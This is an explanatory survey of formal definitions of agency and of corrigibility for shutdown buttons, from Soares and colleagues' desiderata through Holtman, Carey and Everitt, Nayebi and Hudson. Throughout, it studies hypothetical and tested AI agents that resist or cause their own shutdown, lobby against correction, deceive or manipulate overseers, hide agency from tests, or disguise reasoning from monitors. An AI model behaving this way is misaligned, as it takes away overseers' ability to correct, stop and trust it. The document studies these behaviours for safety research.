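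Each object-level variable then gets a mechanism variable, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy. Causal modellers usually assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others. An agent violates this assumption, because a mouse that learns about a change in the ice may change its policy.

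The two kinds of variable allow two kinds of intervention. Picking the mouse up during one run and putting it in the left square is an intervention on its position, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If the ice is changed in every run, the intervention is on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from experience. The experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning, then watches many more runs to find out its new policy.

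### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The procedure has three steps:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
2. Examine each arrow between mechanisms, say from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. Mark it as "terminal" if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything downstream, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything downstream.
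3. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The checks in step 2 separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. They also exclude mechanisms that change for reasons unrelated to their effects.

On the original ice, a mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that goes left gets it with probability 0.3. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, going right succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and going left with probability 0.7. A mouse that has learned this switches to going left, so we draw an arrow from the slipping mechanism to the policy. The mouse also switches to going left if we keep the original ice but put the cheese in the left square nine times in ten, so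 we draw an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy too.

Next, suppose the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to react to the ice, so the arrow from the slipping mechanism isn't terminal. The arrow from the cheese mechanism is terminal, because getting the cheese has no downstream effects to cut off. The mouse stops reacting to the cheese's location only if its choice of direction no longer affects its position. The direction is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither.

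Another mouse might habitually go right every time. On the original ice the two mice behave identically, so MEG gives them the same score. Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies only the mouse that switches as an agent.

### What the theorems establish

The main theorem says that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents if the system satisfies five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two agents share a utility.
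- Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, given what the others do.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks among them in the same order.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- Experimenters can give each variable any deterministic dependence on its causes, in a way that agents can learn about.

Two more theorems give conditions for translating between the graph with mechanisms and the simpler graph of decisions and utilities without losing anything. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

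The main theorem guarantees that the procedure works on systems that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Because the theorem already assumes that decisions adapt to their consequences and other variables don't, it is weaker evidence that the definition fits the ordinary idea of an agent. Evidence for that has to come from examples.

Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which the first assumption fails. In one, a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, so the procedure merges them into one agent. In the other, two agents' choices directly affect only each other's utilities, and the procedure can mistake one agent's choice for a chance event.

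The second assumption matters more for safety. An AI system that expected researchers to shut down anything agent-like could keep its behaviour fixed while they changed the effects of its actions. The procedure would then draw no arrow and find no agent. The system would still be an agent under the informal definition, because it would behave differently if looking passive brought it no advantage. But the procedure would detect this only if the experimenters thought of that advantage and included it in the model, so it isn't robust against a system that tries to defeat it.

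### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

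Kenton and colleagues treat a trained policy in the same way. If a network has learned to press the left button for a reward and its weights are now frozen, it will usually keep pressing left after someone swaps the buttons. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the frozen policy generally doesn't. They think we should often include the process that created a system when we look for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

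The definition lets the user decide whether to include the creation process. If we include it, even the rock can be part of an agent, provided that a plumber chose it to fit the pipe and would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe. A rock that merely rolled there is still not part of an agent.

A system can also adapt its behaviour while its weights are frozen. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies policies that are told how the environment has changed and adapt without retraining. A language model passes the test without further training if it reads in its prompt that someone has swapped the buttons and then presses the other one.

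*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) offers a rival definition that doesn't depend on how the machine was created. It starts from a finished machine and looks for a way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden environment in which it is solving a decision problem. This suits an inspector who has a network but no record of its training. However, a machine can be interpreted as having influence it doesn't have, since even a machine without outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts.

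### Objections from two of the definition's own creators

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both this definition and MEG. In an appendix to the later paper, they and their coauthors point out that the 2022 paper doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. For example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and runs towards it. If we treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable, the mouse has one fixed policy, "go to the cheese", and the procedure finds no agent. If we label the location and the mouse's response as mechanisms, the policy changes with the location and the procedure finds an agent, even though the arrows are the same in both models.

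The 2022 paper contains a partial answer. In repeated runs, a mechanism is something whose changes persist from one run to the next, and an arrow between mechanisms is shorthand for a longer chain of ordinary causes. The ice affects where the mouse ends up in early runs, which affects what it learns and therefore its later policy. If we leave the early runs out of the model, this chain becomes a single arrow from the ice to the policy.

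Kenton and colleagues' definition still requires someone to decide how lasting a change must be to count as a change to a mechanism. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes a slime mould that finds the shortest route through a maze to food, and soon finds the next best when researchers cut that route. Control theorists see a simple goal-seeking system, while cognitive scientists tend to see no agent. The definition can support either view, because the mould has adapted its policy if the cut counts as a change to a mechanism, but has followed the same chemical rules throughout if the cut counts as an ordinary event.

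MacDermott and colleagues also object that the definition gives only a yes-or-no verdict. On the ice, the best direction changes once the mouse slips more than half the time. A mouse that switches direction at that point and one that switches only when it slips nine times in ten both count as agents, even though the first adapts much better. MEG measures degrees of goal-directedness, but it can't distinguish these two mice on the original ice.

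Finally, Kenton and colleagues regard the procedure as theoretical. A model with ten object-level variables also has ten mechanisms, giving 380 ordered pairs of variables. Even if every variable had only two settings, checking each pair against every combination of the other 18 could take about 100 million comparisons. They acknowledge that the arrows can be drawn more efficiently, but each measurement of a policy still requires many runs.

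### An agent hypothesis against a device hypothesis

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already defined agency without interventions, by comparing an "agent" explanation of a system's behaviour with a "device" explanation. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The formula was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigns to the observed path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

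| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |
| Change of goal midway, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| The same path, if agents can't switch goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |

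The verdicts on circling and going straight to a balloon are sensible. But the probability does not measure the degree of agency. The odds in favour of an agent are higher for the inefficient path, at about 98,000 to 1 compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct one, because a longer path provides more evidence. The last two rows show that the verdict can also depend on which agents the observer considers possible.

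Orseau and colleagues would ideally let devices follow any computable rule, with shorter rules more probable. Some of those rules simulate agents, so if describing the simulator takes c bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about 2^c to 1, however long we watch. They therefore consider penalizing rules that take a long time to compute. But this can make everything look like an agent, so they also suggest making complex goals less probable. Xu and Rivera note that the tests covered only small gridworlds.

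Kenton and colleagues object that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress, so a goal can't give a shorter description. They also object that the method considers only what the system actually does, so it can mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent.

The two definitions differ most clearly on AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes Go moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues (2018) regard the network as strongly agent-like because "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights. Under the definition by Kenton and colleagues (2022), the frozen network is not an agent, because it would presumably play the same moves if the rules changed so that the usual winner lost. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat borderline because its goal and its mechanism are about equally simple to describe, whereas Kenton and colleagues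 exclude it unless we include its designers. The 2018 definition is more useful for predicting the network's moves in normal games, while the 2022 definition is more useful for predicting what happens when conditions change.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no one can measure a system's agency without first making choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. Their argument starts from four properties that, on an established account, every agent has:

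- *A boundary.* A person using a stick might or might not include the stick.
- *Being the source of its own actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. Abel and colleagues treat the 2022 procedure as a test of roughly this property, and its result depends on the variables in the model.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that. Excluding such goals requires some further principle.
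- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that responds to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

They conclude that agency, which combines these properties, also depends on the frame. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof to future work.

Abel and colleagues conclude that every measurement of agency depends on the frame, but their premises are narrower. They claim only that the source of action depends on the frame in some cases, and that adaptation does for many systems. Combining the properties doesn't justify the broader conclusion, because a system that has a goal only in frames where it isn't the source of its actions isn't an agent in any frame. To show that a system's agency depends on the frame, one needs a frame in which it has all four properties and another in which it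 lacks at least one. The thermostat meets this condition when one frame includes its designers and the other leaves them out.

A verdict can depend on the choice of variables without being arbitrary. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but physicists can convert it from one frame to another. Kenton and colleagues, who already described their verdicts as relative to the chosen variables, give the beginnings of such a conversion. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. In both cases the omitted variable's label moves to a neighbouring variable, and all three descriptions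 are reasonable.

The argument therefore doesn't refute the 2022 definition, but it does show that anyone claiming to have found an agent must state which variables they used, which of those are mechanisms, and whether the creation process counts. This is easy enough for a thermostat but much harder for an unknown agent inside a neural network, because nobody knows beforehand which variables to use, and a poor choice may hide the agent.

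### What later work has built on the definition

Kenton and colleagues used their procedure to correct earlier safety analyses. For example, a group that included Everitt had proposed that a content recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which would supposedly leave it with no incentive to change those opinions. But developers often train such a model on past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations influenced people. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Adding the mechanisms to the diagram shows this dependence.

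Most later work uses the idea of adaptation without the procedure. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies it to intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action also guaranteed the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. The paper uses a behavioural version of the definition to infer the intentions of language models, but it starts from causal models in which someone has already labelled the decision and the utility.

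Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. They cite the 2022 definition to explain what an agent is, but the proof doesn't depend on it, because the theorem's premise is the agent's performance. The theorem doesn't cover the mouse, because it assumes that decisions don't affect the environment variables on which utility depends. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for environments that do respond to actions, and also shows that an agent concerned only with its next step need not learn how the environment responds.

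In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) build on the framework more directly to determine when a group counts as a single agent. They call a variable an agent if its policy is always a best response under some utility function. They point out that every variable meets this definition, because any policy is a best response if the utility function rates all outcomes equally. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

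This repair is too weak, because it counts a door hinge that rusts in a damp climate as a non-trivial agent. The hinge behaves differently when the climate changes, and its behavior is still a best response under a utility function that values all outcomes equally. Kenton and colleagues' procedure excludes the hinge, because it would rust even if the door's movement had no effect on anything.

The framework nevertheless solves a problem that Kenton and colleagues left open in 2022. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the "critic" learns to predict rewards and the "actor" picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither directly maximizes reward, though the whole system seems to. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could model the pair as a single agent, but didn't say what justified this. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model reproduces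 the effects of interventions on the detailed one, and that its agent maximizes reward. They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts whose mechanisms never respond to anything can't combine into a non-trivial agent.

Their approach can also measure agency by degree instead of giving a yes or no answer. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on pollution levels, and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the effects of changing citizens' preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing changed, the model cut the error by 95.0% under a voting system designed to make honest voting worthwhile, and by 88.6% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model's error was 9.3% larger than under that assumption. This result is harder to interpret, because choosing the citizen at random makes the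 outcome difficult to predict whether or not the country is an agent.

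## Defining corrigibility for a shutdown button

An agent that adapts to the effects of its actions may also adapt to the prospect of someone switching it off. A chatbot that aims for long conversations, for example, does better if nobody can end them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. They gave four informal criteria for such a system:

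- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

To have something they could study mathematically, they narrowed the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers supply two utility functions. The "normal" one describes the task and may contain mistakes, and the other rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one utility function that meets five desiderata:

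1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes the normal utility function.

The second list drops three things from the first: corrections other than shutdown, the repair of safety measures, and manipulation that doesn't concern the button. It also adds the third and fifth desiderata, which have no direct counterpart among the informal criteria. Soares and colleagues wrote that a solution must meet "at least" these five desiderata and that they weren't yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. They regarded the button as a small model of a larger problem.

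### Balancing two utility functions

The simplest combination uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown one if somebody does. The agent's behaviour then depends on how much utility it gets for shutting down. Suppose normal operation gives the agent a utility of 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 50%. The agent can change this probability to 10% or 90% by deceiving them, but doing so reduces its normal utility by 1. The table shows its expected utility.

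| Value of shutting down | Stay honest | Deceive to avoid a press | Deceive to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent stays honest only if it values shutting down about as much as continuing to run. If it values shutting down too much, it may deliberately cause harm to frighten the programmers into pressing the button.

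The right value to place on shutdown changes with the agent's prospects, so Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, a method that keeps adjusting it. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a bonus equal to the normal utility it would have expected without a press, minus the utility it expects from shutting down. They proved that such an agent never gives up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely.

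However, the agent also won't give up any utility to ensure that people can stop the machines it builds, so it fails the fourth desideratum. It can also gain by pressing its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10, and the bonus would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third desideratum.

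Soares and colleagues also saw a conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata. An agent that only maximizes its normal utility has no reason to devote resources to keeping its successors stoppable, so someone must decide how much it should devote. They knew of no solution that met all five desiderata. Thornley later proved in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that if an agent meets a few conditions that look harmless, it will often interfere with its shutdown button, either by blocking a press or by bringing one about.

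### Holtman's six properties

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman tried to meet all five desiderata with a "safety layer", a correction to the reward function of any agent that maximizes utility. Holtman also added a sixth desideratum, that the agent must maintain the equipment it will need to carry out its shutdown task.

His running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. It gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People turn against petrol cars and press a button that changes the reward for each petrol car to −2. They press it after the sixth time step unless the agent gives up a tenth of its production to lobby for a delay. Without the correction, the simulated agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. With the correction, it built petrol cars until the button was pressed and electric cars afterwards, however effective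 lobbying was.

The correction resembles utility indifference. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the value of carrying on as before, minus the value of what it can achieve under the new rewards. It therefore plans roughly as if the button will never be pressed. In one simulation, it stopped production just before the press to build extra petrol capacity that it never used. In another, it let its equipment for electric cars break down because saving it would have meant making one fewer petrol car. Holtman dealt with the second problem by adding a large penalty for any state in which the agent couldn't perform its task to a minimum standard after a press.

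His proofs assume, among other things, that the agent keeps its reward function intact. This assumption can fail in what he calls a hostile universe. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six.

Holtman proves that, when the assumptions hold, the agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward function (plus the penalty) before the button is pressed, and exactly like one with the shutdown reward function afterwards. These results cover the fifth and first desiderata, respectively. He also proves that the agent has an incentive to protect the shutdown part of its reward function, which covers part of the fourth.

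His case for the other desiderata is weaker. For the second and third, he relies on engineers to give the agent a reason not to tamper with the button. In a simulation where pressing or disabling the button raised output by 1% for one step, the agent did one or the other. For the rest of the fourth, he expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can stop. But his reward function counts only finished cars, so it gives the agent no reason to put a stop function in a helper that builds only petrol engines. For the sixth, he relies on simulations of the penalty.

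### The dispute over the word "corrigible"

Holtman later wrote on an online forum for alignment research that people had developed agents that provably meet more of the 2015 desiderata, and linked to his paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped write the 2015 list, replied that he hadn't looked at the paper yet but would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed. Alex Turner, who studies why AI agents might seek power, agreed that the claims were big. Turner later said he'd had about half an hour and had read about six of the paper's 35 pages before commenting.

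Turner mainly objected that Holtman called an agent corrigible when he meant that it satisfied a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. Turner recommended separate names for the property and the behaviour. In his own work he writes "POWER" for a formal quantity and "power" for the ordinary idea, and argues separately that the first is a reasonable proxy for the second. He also thought that indifference to a button was necessary but not sufficient for corrigibility, and asked how an advanced agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

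Holtman agreed that Turner's description of the paper was broadly correct, but asked why anyone would expect anything else from a mathematical paper. He had defined his terms by the 2015 list and had limited his claim in the abstract to "non-hostile universes". He said mathematicians often use a word both informally and in a defined sense, and that capitalizing the defined term wouldn't stop readers from complaining that the definition didn't match their intuitions. He wanted any press of the button to stop the agent, even one by the rock, because he didn't trust a learned detector to recognize people in every emergency. He suspected his critics of wanting a perfect guarantee, which nobody could give.

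Turner answered that he was judging the abstract, not the paper's contributions. The abstract described a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", which he read as a claim about how real systems would behave once deployed. He paraphrased the claim as saying that the layer significantly increases the probability that such agents won't resist correction, and Holtman accepted this paraphrase.

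This concession supports Turner's case for separate names, because the theorems give no such probability for real systems. Holtman needed the ordinary meaning of "corrigible" and a separate argument to get from the formal property to the claim about deployed agents. He was right, however, that he had stated his conditions. If Turner had read further, he could also have made a more specific objection. Holtman said in the discussion that he had proved his agent meets all six desiderata, but his paper's review of them relies on design measures and simulations for several.

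Holtman himself found the best counterexample, which he described in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman 2020). In a second version of the factory, people will soon disable the agent's petrol equipment if they see it still making petrol cars after they have updated its reward function. The agent plans as if its reward function will never change, so it expects to keep making petrol cars after the update and to lose the equipment. Delaying the update would delay that loss, so the agent lobbies for a delay, but only when its lobbying power is moderate, with each lobbying action delaying the update by 0.4 to 0.8 time steps.

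In a revision of the 2019 paper, Holtman acknowledges that an agent can provably satisfy all six desiderata and still lobby in this way. Yet on an ordinary reading, lobbying to delay the update breaks the second desideratum. The 2020 paper concludes that a direct, loophole-free measure of unwanted manipulation isn't tractable. By the time of the dispute, Holtman was avoiding the word "corrigibility" in his technical papers where he could, because he had found that people's intuitions about it varied so much.

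### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from what people want a shutdown button to achieve. They use a causal model in which the agent's early behaviour can affect whether a human requests shutdown. The agent then responds, the system either shuts down or doesn't, and the human gets some utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

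- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and anything it has built shut down with certainty. This must hold even if someone sets the request by intervention, so it covers requests that the human would never normally make.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0.

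Without the third condition, caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose its work has a 60% chance of being worth 5 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20, the human can tell which, and shutting down is worth 0. A vigilant human stops the agent in the bad case, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 5 = 3. Now suppose the agent first takes over the power grid, so that switching it off would cause blackouts worth −30. In the bad case, even a vigilant human now lets the agent continue, because −20 is better than −30. The expected utility falls to −5, although the agent is obedient. Caution excludes this agent because shutting it down has an expected utility of −30.

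The three conditions together imply that the agent benefits the human, or at least does no harm on average. Consider any information the human might have when deciding whether to request shutdown. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

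expected utility with the agent ≥ expected utility if it always shuts down ≥ 0

where the second step is the caution condition. Because that condition is also an average, the agent may still make itself indispensable in some situations if shutting it down is valuable enough in others.

This theorem is the kind of evidence that Wentworth's acid test requires, since it shows that the definition implies something people expect of a controllable system. Turner had suggested that people want corrigible systems because of "non-obstruction", meaning that such systems wouldn't get in people's way if their goals changed. Carey and Everitt also prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when, after any change in the human's values and behaviour that doesn't undermine their vigilance, having the agent is still at least as good for the human as shutting it down.

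A chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what they say fails this test. It can still serve the user well if it has worked out what they really want and its disobedience cancels out the manipulation. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, shutting the chatbot down would be better.

### Manipulation that the definition allows

Carey and Everitt compare their definition with each of the four informal criteria. Obedience covers the first criterion, assistance with shutdown. The request must actually lead to shutdown, which covers the third criterion, on broken safety measures. Shutdown includes shutting down any agents the system has created, which covers the fourth. The definition covers these criteria only for shutdown, because the model contains no other kind of correction.

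The definition covers only part of the second criterion, which forbids manipulation and deception. An agent that satisfies it can't avoid shutdown by threatening or deceiving the user or by withholding information, but it can still manipulate the user in other ways if it also does enough good. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user would prefer this to shutdown, so the agent satisfies the definition, although it clearly violates the second criterion. The agent may also manipulate the user into being vigilant.

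The definition has no counterpart to the fifth desideratum either. An agent that always shuts down immediately satisfies the definition if shutting down is harmless, even though such an agent is useless.

Another difference is that the original criterion concerns what an agent *attempts*, so formalizing it directly would have required a definition of intent. Carey and Everitt defined behaviour instead because testers can check it without access to the agent's internals or assuming that it maximizes a utility function.

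Under the behavioural approach, a hostile system can be shutdown instructable for as long as its restraints work. Soares and colleagues had already thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, and compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Whether a system passes also depends on the human, so the same chatbot might pass with an attentive user and fail with a tired one.

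These properties are hard to measure because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes a task reward subject to their three conditions, but admit that anyone who knew the human's utility function could build an agent to maximize it directly. They hope approximate methods, such as training AI advisers to debate a plan's merits, can get close enough to vigilance in practice. The three older methods they examine, including utility indifference, guarantee shutdown instructability only under strong assumptions.

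### Newer agents that meet the 2015 list

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025; workshop version 2026) restates the five desiderata as the definition of corrigibility. Nayebi first proves that no agent maximizing a single ordinary reward can satisfy all five in every environment where the agent can permanently rewire its reward to a higher level and the reward function wrongly treats some catastrophes as good.

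Nayebi's solution gives the agent five scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that put safety first. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task scores lie between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without waiting for approval, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted sum by 14. The most it could gain on truthfulness, irreversible effects and the task together is 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, so it waits. Nayebi proves that in the one-step version, the best policy always waits for approval when it can. Further theorems extend the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create other agents, and bound the probability of failure when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly.

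These results change what several items on the list mean. The 2015 agent worked until someone pressed a button, whereas Nayebi's agent asks before it acts. Nayebi replaces the ban on causing the button to be pressed with requirements to be truthful and have low impact. The order of the weights also settles how much the agent should sacrifice for safety, which Soares and colleagues left open. They warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

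They had also rejected adding penalties for deception to a utility function, because an agent that still gains from misleading people will look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. Nayebi's truthfulness score has such a gap. It checks only whether each statement is true, so an assistant that misleads someone with selected true statements still gets the maximum score.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible in this sense without benefiting the human, and vice versa. To show that the new agent is beneficial, the paper assumes vigilance and caution and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. This use in a later proof is good evidence that their definition is usable. But Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the human is vigilant, which Nayebi only assumes.

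*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead modifies an agent's existing goal, and covers any authorized change to that goal as well as shutdown. The method first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent them. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, adds a small bonus for accepting, and makes the agent care only about this immediate reward.

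Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10 if the agent refuses any shutdown request, and a detour to disable the request signal is worth 8. Under the new goal, going straight is worth 10 with refusal and slightly more with acceptance, while the detour is worth about 8 either way. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request. Hudson reports that this worked in simple gridworlds, and that a prompt-based version greatly reduced how often language models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

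According to Hudson, the method satisfies the first, second, third and fifth desiderata, and an extension handles the fourth. Vigilance and caution have to come from the original goal. But Hudson's formal definition is weaker than the method. Under this definition, a goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it will survive authorized updates never changes which actions are best. An agent that cares only about an immediate reward for disabling its off switch meets the definition, because it would disable the switch whether or not its goal was going to survive. Hudson recognizes that making an agent short-sighted can leave it with a direct reward for protecting its goal, and designed the other steps of the method to remove this reward.

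### Agreement on a list and agreement on a concept

Holtman, Nayebi and Hudson all appeal to the same five desiderata, but other researchers dispute the list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the third desideratum because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down. Soares and colleagues included it because an agent might do harm to get people to press the button. Both concerns are reasonable, but the desideratum's wording doesn't distinguish an agent that honestly reports a dangerous fault from one that starts a fire so that people will shut it down. The table compares what four accounts require.

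| Requirement | Informal criteria (2015) | Five desiderata (2015) | Thorstad | Carey and Everitt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down on request | Yes | Yes | Yes, in specified circumstances | Yes |
| Accept other corrections | Yes | No | No | No |
| Avoid manipulation unrelated to shutdown | Yes | No | No | No |
| Avoid causing its own shutdown | No | Yes | No | No |
| Keep its creations stoppable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
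| Otherwise pursue its task | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the first requirement appears in all four columns, and even that one needs interpretation. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which researchers gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would start a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. But when a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been uncertainty about what the instructions required.

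Agents that satisfy the same list can also behave differently. Just before an expected change of instructions, Holtman's agent may start building equipment it will never use. Hudson's agent would probably do the same, since it chooses actions as if it were going to refuse the change. Nayebi's agent would ask for approval first.

Tarski's requirement for truth was much more restrictive, because any two definitions that satisfy it agree on which sentences are true. The 2015 list allows agents that differ on matters their overseers would care about, including one that lobbies against its own correction. Passing all five desiderata is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is corrigible, though failing one is good evidence that it isn't, at least where people accept that desideratum. Researchers who use the list agree on some necessary conditions and a useful test problem, but not yet on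 the concept of corrigibility.

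## Defining corrigibility as human power: a measure its author withdrew

Max Harms, a researcher who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with some of the people behind the 2015 desiderata, thinks the desiderata all follow from one simple concept. He compares building corrigibility out of separate requirements to growing an animal's organs one at a time and stitching them together. In 2024 he proposed that a corrigible AI system acts to empower its principal (the person or people who oversee it) to fix flaws in the system and in what it has done. He also wrote a formula for "empower" but warned that it "almost certainly doesn't actually capture" what he meant by corrigibility. In 2025 he reported that an AI maximizing the formula would try to ruin the world.

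### What the formula measures

In Harms's account, people have power over something if their values shape it through their actions. He first thought of comparing what happens when a person acts with what happens when they do nothing. But suppose Alice's body language reveals her values, and an AI rearranges the world to suit her as soon as she does anything at all. She gets what she wants, yet it makes no difference which action she chooses, so she has no power in Harms's sense. To isolate the effect of the action, he imagined people acting out of character:

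power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, picked independently from a fixed distribution Q. E is the average over these picks and over chance events. The outcome d is what happens if the person has values v′ but acts as someone with values v would. The outcome d′ is what happens if they have values v′ and act on them. The formula uses v to score both outcomes.

The first term therefore measures how well an action serves the values it expresses when nothing else about the person points to those values. The second term is a baseline that measures how good the world would be by those same values if the person had acted on others. Harms subtracted it so that a score of zero would mean the person had no power.

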